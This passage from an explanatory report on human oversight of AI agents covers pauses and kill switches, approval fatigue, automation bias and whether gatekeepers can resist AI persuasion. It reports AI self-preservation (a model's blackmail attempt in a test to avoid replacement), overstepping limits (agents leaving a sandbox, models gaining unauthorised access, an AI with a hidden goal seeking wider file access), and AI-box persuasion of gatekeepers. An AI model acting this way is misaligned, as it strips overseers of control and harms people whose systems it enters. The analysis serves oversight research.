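OpenAI also deliberately stopped some of its own research. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of the month. According to Forlini, this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

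The two causes were the Hugging Face incident and Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. The company used the time to strengthen and test its research systems, and it moved staff to safety work. Customers could still use its products throughout.

The pause shows that a leading developer can hold back valuable work for weeks when its management wants to. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do in an emergency, because the executives decided after the damage was done, chose what to stop and had time to prepare, whereas the on-call staff in June had to decide about a run in progress.

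Competitors did not have to join the pause. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had disclosed in July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost control of an ordinary computer program. A technician had failed to install new trading software on one of eight servers. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. The emails were not meant as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

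In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the faulty system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the fault to those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. It needed an emergency rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

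Knight's staff wanted to understand the problem before stopping the system, and OpenAI's responders may have wanted the same during the five and a half hours on 19 July. At Knight, even a rule to pause after 30 minutes of uncertainty would have stopped the system too late to save most of the money. Software that can do great harm in minutes has to be stopped before anyone diagnoses the problem. A limit on trading losses could have stopped Knight's system automatically.

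In some ways, though, Knight had an easier problem than an AI company has. Its program followed fixed instructions and could not look for a way around a block. Knight also bore the losses itself, in a form any trader understands, so it had every reason to act quickly. An AI agent may harm strangers instead, and its owner may learn of it days later from someone else's blog.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

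Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Such missiles would take about half an hour to arrive. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

Within minutes he reported that the warning was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later put his chances of being right at about even. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warning. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack, because people above him would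 have decided whether to retaliate.

Petrov's case is a good argument for human judgement. He knew things about war that nobody had built into the warning system, and he used that knowledge to correct it. A rule to treat every alarm as genuine unless disproved would have required him to accept this false alarm, since he couldn't disprove it.

That does not make OpenAI's rule wrong. For Petrov, acting on a false alarm could have contributed to a nuclear war, while a paused test can start again the next morning. In both cases the safer default is the action that people can reverse. So automation is more acceptable for pausing an AI agent than for launching missiles, and shutting down an AI system that controls a power grid may need a human check.

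Petrov's success is also weak evidence of how often people judge alarms correctly, because he is famous for having been right. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alarm on 27 June and similarly decided that it did not call for drastic action, but they were wrong.

### Reasons not to press the switch

Someone who recognises a danger may still have good personal or commercial reasons to let the system run. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," because a stop costs a company money and helps its competitors. In *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026), researchers said that the leading companies were too focused on racing.

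An employee who can shut the system down has reason to hesitate, because people will see the disruption from a false alarm and know who caused it. Even a stop that prevents harm can be hard to tell from a false alarm, since the harm never happens. Leaving the system running usually turns out fine, and if it doesn't, several other people probably missed the same signs. Requiring several people to agree would spread the blame for a stop but could also delay it.

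A simple model shows how a company's interests can differ from everyone else's. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm if it is, s the share of that harm the company would pay for, and C the cost of stopping. The company gains by stopping when

p × s × H > C.

Suppose stopping costs $5 million and the harm would be $200 million. If the company had to pay for all the harm, stopping would be worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeded 2.5 percent. If it expects to pay for only 30 percent of the harm, it will wait until the probability exceeds 8.3 percent. Between those two probabilities, continuing benefits the company but leaves society worse off.

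**Drills** can reduce C, because staff who have rehearsed a shutdown can carry it out faster, disrupt less and restart sooner. In the example, halving the cost of a stop lowers the company's threshold from 8.3 to about 4.2 percent. A drill before July might also have revealed that OpenAI had no quick way to halt all its ExploitGym runs. But practice may not make people willing to act. Airline pilots rehearse abandoning landings in simulators, and many airlines promise not to punish them for doing so, yet pilots still continue most unstable approaches.

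**Automatic triggers** handle the problem of blame better because the employee on duty no longer has to decide. They can also handle the problem of competition if they apply to everyone. US stock exchanges normally halt all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, so no firm loses business to a rival that stays open. AI developers have no such common trigger. Each company chooses its own threshold and which systems to monitor, so the pressure shifts from the employee on duty to whoever makes those choices. A company worried about false stops can raise the threshold long before any emergency, when few people are paying attention.

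**Legal protection** could shield an employee who stops a system in good faith from dismissal, and the company from customers' claims over the interruption. It would not restore the company's lost sales or its lead, so the law may also have to make failing to stop a dangerous system more expensive by raising s, the share of the harm the company pays for. If that share rose from 30 to 60 percent for incidents like OpenAI's, the company's threshold in the example would again fall to about 4.2 percent.

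California's lawsuit is an early attempt to do this, apart from the bills that the incident prompted in Congress. The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would total $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants compensation for victims and an order against the company's practices, which could cost OpenAI much more.

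Liability for ignoring warnings gives a company a reason to stop dangerous systems, but also a reason to look less closely or write less down. METR says that while drafting its report, it considered whether its findings might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. A law that penalised companies for failing to stop dangerous systems would therefore work better if it also required them to monitor those systems and report incidents, so that they could not protect themselves by failing to notice them.

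## Does a person who approves each action catch the dangerous ones?

An agent that needs approval has to wait for it, whereas OpenAI's agents kept running in June 2026 while staff considered an alarm. But a user can approve a dangerous request in a second without reading it, and the action then goes ahead. In experiments published in 2026, people reviewing agents' requests stopped from 5 percent to about 60 percent of those they should have refused.

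### What an approver needs

Suppose a programming assistant asks its user for permission to delete a database. To decide well, the user needs time to look into the request, information about what the command will delete, and the skill to understand it. The user also needs the authority to refuse and a realistic alternative to approving, such as another way to finish the job.

Time is often short. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that the people overseeing them are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

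Even when the prompt shows the exact command, the user may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains.

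An employee who has the right to refuse an action will use it less if every refusal means explaining a delay to a manager. If the screen only offers options to approve or deny, the employee may have to choose between allowing a doubtful action and leaving a task unfinished. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle approval prompts, recommends letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

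An approval step must also use separate software to block the action until the person answers. Telling a model to ask first is not enough, because the model may not follow the instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

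### Why attention and skill fade

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a job because they expect the machine to do it better than people, and then ask a person to supervise the machine. That person does the job less often and gradually loses the skill needed to judge the machine's work or take over. A programmer quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

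People also struggle to keep watching a display closely when very little happens on it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot do so for more than about half an hour. Both problems get worse as the machine improves, because faults become rarer and the person gets less practice.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking, can affect experts as well as novices. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. Someone with several tasks tends to give less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling.

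Experiments can measure the bias by asking people for their own judgement first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

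When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. They had looked at the evidence rather than deferring blindly, but were misled when it appeared to support the wrong answer.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged with AI support whether more or less than 25 percent of the cells in tissue samples were tumour cells. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, while correct advice fixed a wrong one in only 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Explaining the advice does not reliably protect people from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians'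 accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

None of these failures requires an AI system that is trying to persuade anyone. Ordinary mistakes, presented in the usual confident way, are enough.

### Programmers checking an agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues tested vigilance more directly. Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

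The programmers fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed more defects (57 percent) than beginners (17 percent), although each of these groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single success can be enough to make people relax. Users of an agent that is right 199 times out of 200 would rarely have a recent failure to keep them alert.

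The people who caught a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and spent more of their time not typing. An employer therefore can't tell from keystrokes or clicks whether someone is reviewing carefully. The reviewer's own confidence is also a poor guide.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a statistical review of more than 100 experiments, is the most cited evidence on this question. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Combining them improved results when the person alone was better than the AI, and worsened results when the AI alone was better.

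Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

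AI helps people, but adding a person to a good AI system often makes the results worse. The second finding is more relevant to approval steps, and it will probably apply more often as models become more capable. However, these are averages across tasks with very different results, and the reviewers made only small checks of their agents' work.

An approver also has a narrower job than most people in those experiments, because they can only allow or refuse what the agent proposes. They cannot turn a safe action into a dangerous one. At worst, they let through what the agent would have done anyway and refuse some harmless requests. So although the meta-analyses give reason to doubt that a person's judgement will add much to the machine's, they do not show that approval steps make agents more dangerous.

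### Members of the public supervising an agent

Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven oversteps. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

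| How participants controlled the agent | Oversteps blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Decided on actions an AI reviewer referred to them | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Set standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who decided on every action spent less than eight seconds on each and refused about 6 percent of the necessary ones. Some of the oversteps they approved were fairly harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68 percent of the oversteps. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

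Standing rules did worst because people mostly put off deciding until the action came up. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. All three groups reported a strong sense of control. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so comparisons with that group are less reliable.

### What developers have measured

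Companies that sell coding agents now acknowledge that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the same problem at Cursor, which makes a competing agent.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reported company data showing that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approved 93 percent of its permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of requests if only one in 200 were dangerous. It is more revealing that users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work,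 but only 3 percent of individual requests.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions.

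The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so human approval added almost no protection against this kind of danger.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with auto mode, so it had an interest in the humans doing poorly. The testers were also working in a test environment, and professionals may take more care when guarding their own systems. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start, which could explain part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent.

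Yan's participants had a much higher catch rate than Anthropic's testers (60 percent versus 14 percent). They judged only 18 requests, written in plain language, and more than a third were oversteps. The testers faced one dangerous command among many routine technical ones. Research on vigilance would predict this gap, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove that explanation.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The experienced users have in effect replaced an approval step with a kill switch. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but their supervision is no longer fail-safe, because the agent keeps going unless they notice something wrong.

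Many users turn the approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of damage. Some of those users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, concludes that continuous review by developers is unlikely to scale as agents work for longer on their own.

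### One thousand requests

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. A reviewer stops 60 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the rest, which is close to what Yan's first group achieved. On average:

- dangerous requests stopped: 5 × 0.6 = 3
- dangerous requests approved: 5 × 0.4 = 2
- harmless requests refused: 995 × 0.05 ≈ 50

The reviewer stops most of the dangerous requests. But if a single dangerous action could be catastrophic, the reviewer must stop all five, and the chance of that is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The next table keeps the 1,000 requests and varies only the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer stops.

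| Share of dangerous requests stopped | Average number stopped, out of 5 | Chance of stopping all 5 | Chance of stopping none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts) | 0.25 | Almost zero | 77% |
| 13.6% (the testers overall) | 0.7 | Almost zero | 48% |
| 60% | 3 | 8% | 1% |
| 89% (auto mode) | 4.5 | 56% | Almost zero |
| 98% | 4.9 | 90% | Almost zero |

These chances assume that each decision is independent. If the five dangerous requests looked alike, the reviewer might recognise all of them or none. The chance of catching all five could then be as high as 60 percent, with a 40 percent chance of missing them all.

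Only 3 of about 53 refusals are correct, so a reviewer who refuses a request will usually turn out to have been wrong. A reviewer who learns from this will refuse less. Reviewing 1,000 requests also takes more than two hours at Yan's pace of eight seconds each, and more than two working days at a minute each.

People may therefore catch more dangerous actions if they are asked to review fewer requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 percent. In a set of 125 difficult agent actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer received every action, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, even though some dangerous actions then went unreviewed.

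Given 1,000 requests with evenly spread levels of danger, the same reviewer would catch an average of only 1.2 of the 5 dangerous ones. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the simulation can't be used to find the best cut-off. It does show that a reviewer's attention is limited and that every harmless request uses some of it.

### When there are only seconds to decide

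Human judgement can fail under extreme time pressure, as it did when US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These batteries track incoming missiles by radar and fire interceptors at them. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border misidentified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile aimed at the battery's radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriots shot it down, killing the pilot.

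A British military inquiry into the first case found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but too little time and information to use it well. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real missile could have killed them.

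The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted the large number of friendly aircraft that the system could misidentify. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in a month, so even a very rare error was likely to occur at least once. Bainbridge had pointed out twenty years earlier that a person cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer can decide faster than the person.

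US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The U.S. Department of Defense's January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not necessarily manual control of it. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons, the military systems most like the AI agents of 2026.

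A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive, though the directive's wording does not guarantee this.

The policy may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would speed up deployment, shorten testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the "appropriate levels" phrase into law.

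Written rules may not be followed in practice. A congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### Green's argument against oversight rules

The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This places the blame for a bad decision on someone who may have had only a minute to correct it.

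In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a human overseer creates a false sense of security. When an algorithm does harm, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame the overseer.

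If Green is right, an approval step can do harm even though the reviewer can only block requests. In the example of 1,000 requests, the reviewer lets through 40 percent of the dangerous ones. Suppose that having a reviewer persuades an organisation to use a riskier agent, which makes 13 dangerous requests per thousand instead of 5. About five will then get through, the same number as with the safer agent and no reviewer, but the organisation can now blame an employee for them.

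Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. Lawmakers still generally rely on individual overseers, and the EU has made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems.

His criticism is strongest when an organisation uses oversight to excuse a system it should not have adopted, and weaker when approval is an extra safeguard on a system that is acceptable without it. Anthropic's planted commands provide the kind of evidence he asks for, and that evidence weakens the case for routine approval of technical commands. It is less informative about a person who examines a handful of important decisions.

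### When approval does help

Approval works best when there are few decisions and each one deserves attention. The contrast between plans and individual requests in Claude Code suggests this, although users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work. This finding is only a correlation, but it supports giving people the decisions they judge best instead of asking them to repeat all of the machine's checks.

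A useful explanation tells the approver what the action will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing users more clearly what an action's consequences are and whether they can reverse it. For a deletion, a prompt might give the number of files, their owner and the date of the last backup. An argument that the agent is right may be less useful, since physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

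A fallible approver is better suited to reversible decisions, because a mistake does less harm and people can learn from it. Dissanayake's programmers fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Because a mistaken approval of an irreversible action cannot be undone, such actions deserve the most careful review but should not depend on review alone. Engineers can often make them reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

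An organisation can also test its approvers with planted requests, as Anthropic did. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with X-ray machines that occasionally add the image of a weapon to the scan of a harmless bag. This measures how often screeners catch weapons and means they see weapons more often.

Software can do the first sorting. Suppose an automatic check refers 40 of the 1,000 requests to a person, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. If the reviewer uses the extra time per request to stop 90 percent of those 4, the average number of dangerous requests stopped rises from 3 to 3.6, and false refusals fall from about 50 to 2. The fifth dangerous request never reaches a person, so the automatic check must miss very few. The gain also depends on the reviewer using the extra time. In Yan's study, the AI reviewer referred every overstep to a person, and people still approved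 46 percent of them.

Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers are using.

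## Can a human gatekeeper resist persuasion and pressure?

The people in those experiments had to catch ordinary mistakes, but a gatekeeper may also have to deal with an AI system that argues for its own release. An old proposal called AI boxing would run a dangerous AI on a sealed computer that can exchange text with one person and do nothing else. That person would let it out only once convinced that it was safe. If the seal holds, containment depends on whether the AI can persuade that person to release it.

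Few developers confine a system this strictly. They routinely connect their models to the internet, and OpenAI's agents left their sandbox in 2026 without human approval. But people still decide whether a new model is fit for release and whether to give an agent more access, and an AI system could influence both decisions.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was arguing with people who thought boxing an AI would work because they could always refuse to let it out. He believed that an AI far more intelligent than a human could change their minds through text alone, and he offered to play the AI himself. He promised Nathan Russell $10 and David McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box, but both let him out.

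After the second game he wrote down a set of rules:

- The players talk for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to stay engaged, but may be as stubborn or illogical as they like.
- The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick does not count.
- The AI player decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI.
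- The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting friends or a committee.
- Neither player reveals what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. A player called Tuxedage won three games as the AI and lost three. Across all their games, the two won 6 of 11, but their success was unusual. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage could find only one other AI win among the many games people had played.

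Players on both sides were overconfident. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes games against two gatekeepers who each paid $300 to play. The gatekeepers put their chances of losing at 2 percent and under 1 percent, while Tuxedage put them at 90 and 85 percent. Both gatekeepers won, but found it much harder than expected. Afterwards they thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80 or 90 percent of the time. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch describes expecting an easy win but giving in to a housemate after about four hours.

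### What the games can show

If the players' reports are honest, some people are wrong to be certain that nobody could persuade them. That answers the people Yudkowsky was arguing with, but it does not show how often a real gatekeeper would fail. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. A gatekeeper might have given in to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Other people read the logs of some of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This makes it less likely that the results were made up, but it does not explain why the games ended as they did. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected readers to say that they would never have fallen for the arguments. A reader made that objection when pinkgothic (2015) published *How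 To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*.

The players also volunteered, and many already cared about the risks of AI. One reader of datawitch's post admitted to winning as gatekeeper and not reporting it, so the published games probably overstate how often the AI side wins. The stakes were also low, because a gatekeeper who gives in loses only a little money and some pride, and knows that no dangerous AI will be released. Another reader offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could persuade them to release the AI. If that reader lost, it would be much better evidence that gatekeepers can be persuaded.

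Other features of the game favour the gatekeeper. The AI player has only human abilities and a few hours, while a real system might talk to the same person every working day for months. Nobody can say whether these features outweigh the ones that favour the AI.

### How persuasive AI is

Experiments with large samples give a better idea of what current models can do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35 percent when a human did. Claude's influence weakened over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders'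 influence did not.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used newer models and stronger human opponents in 18,978 conversations. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The table compares the results with those of chats about a non-political topic.

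| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, but they improved so little that it could have been due to chance. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

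The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It answered within a second, in about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The fading offers a gatekeeper little protection, because a release may be irreversible even if the gatekeeper soon regrets it.

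People were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that methods of making models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with permission to lie could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Later corrections reversed the damage, but a correction helps a gatekeeper only if it comes before the decision.

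### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

A survey respondent risks nothing by moving a slider, whereas a gatekeeper who breaks a rule may lose a job or cause a disaster. Suppose a gatekeeper will release an AI only when at least 95 percent sure that it is safe, and that a conversation can raise this confidence by 13 percentage points. A gatekeeper who starts at 60 percent ends at 73 and still refuses, but one who starts at 85 percent ends at 98 and releases the AI. An average shift is therefore little help in predicting a gatekeeper's decision unless we know how close the gatekeeper already is to agreeing.

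Experiments on behaviour support the same conclusion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI models encouraged participants to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition is a far smaller step than breaking a safety rule, but if gatekeepers respond similarly, an employee who already thinks the confinement is excessive is a greater risk than one who doesn't.

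*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a gatekeeper's decision. In the study, 120 people each made four choices with an AI's help, and in two of the four the AI had a hidden goal. In one scenario, a programming assistant tried to get access to the user's whole home folder. Without any protection, people made the choice that served the AI's hidden goal 65 percent of the time. However, the situations were invented and the participants had not been told to refuse.

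None of these experiments tested trained staff with such orders, so we don't know how often they would give in. Even a low rate could matter over time. If a gatekeeper has probability q of giving in during any one shift, independently of the others, the probability of giving in at least once in n shifts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Over a year of 250 shifts, the chance of at least one failure is 22 percent if q is 0.1 percent and 92 percent if q is 1 percent. The real figure might be lower, because people may become more resistant with practice, as Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did. It might be higher if the gatekeeper grows fond of the system.

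### Attachment, bribes, threats and false information

Attachment to an AI has already affected a tester. In 2022 Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine came to believe that the model was sentient and said so publicly. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes this as inadvertent persuasion, because nobody had given LaMDA the goal of convincing him. Lemoine was not guarding a confined AI, but a gatekeeper who believed the same thing might see confinement as cruelty.

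Prison guards are human gatekeepers too. One of datawitch's readers noted that prisoners have every reason to talk guards into letting them out, and almost always fail. But attachment can lead prison staff to break the rules. In 2015, two murderers escaped from a prison in Dannemora, New York, using tools that an employee had smuggled in after growing close to them.

Yudkowsky's rules exclude real bribes and threats, but a real AI would not have to follow them. An agent with access to money could pay someone, and even a confined system could offer valuable advice as a bribe or threaten to reveal a secret. The clearest evidence that models will make threats is Claude 4's attempt to blackmail a fictional supervisor in Anthropic's 2025 test. The experimenters had placed compromising information where the model would find it and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. Because the supervisor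 was fictional, the test could not show whether the threat would have worked on a real person.

False information can defeat even an honest, calm and loyal gatekeeper. A person who has promised to release only a safe system will release a dangerous one if false evidence convinces them that it is safe. Before playing, Alexei, one of the two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage, worried that he would have to open the box if the AI player declared that its makers had taken extraordinary care over safety. He asked for a rule change so that the gatekeeper would decide such facts, and he thought afterwards that he would have lost without the change.

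### Pressure from employers and customers

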